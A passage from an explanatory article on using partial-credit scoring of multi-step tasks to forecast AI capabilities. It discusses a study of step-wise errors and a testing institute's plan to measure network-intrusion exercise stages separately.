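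Son and colleagues had GPT-4o compare each answer with a reference solution and identify the step where the answer went wrong. They then fitted straight lines to the weaker models' results and used them to predict the results of the top five. For both types of question, the predictions were accurate at every intermediate step but failed at the last one. They suggest that the sudden rise came from errors accumulating over the steps rather than from a new ability.

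Their result fits this explanation poorly. Suppose three models get each step right 50%, 70% and 90% of the time. They complete six steps in 1.6%, 12% and 53% of their answers, and all seven in 0.8%, 8% and 48%. These patterns are similar, so a line that works for six steps should come close for seven. A failure only at the last step suggests that step differs in some way.

For the date questions, the last step is an obvious candidate. In the published example, it converts an ordinary date to the lunar calendar, which takes knowledge that the earlier arithmetic does not. A model without that knowledge could get four of the five steps right and never give a correct answer. The zodiac questions are harder to explain because their last step is a simple division. The researchers expect that splitting the tasks into smaller steps would reveal straight trends throughout, but they have not tested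 this.

Partial credit is most useful for forecasting when testers measure the hard steps separately. Imagine an exercise with four parts, each of which a model completes 30% of the time. The model finishes the whole exercise in 0.8% of attempts, so testers would need about 370 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. If they could start the model at the beginning of each part, ten attempts per part would give a rough estimate of each success rate and show which part is hardest for the model. Multiplying the four rates would give a very rough finishing rate, provided the model does as well from a prepared starting point as after completing the earlier parts itself.

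The institute plans something similar for its hardest exercise. According to Mathur, the next version will have two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside, so testers can separately measure how well a model gets in and what it can do once inside.
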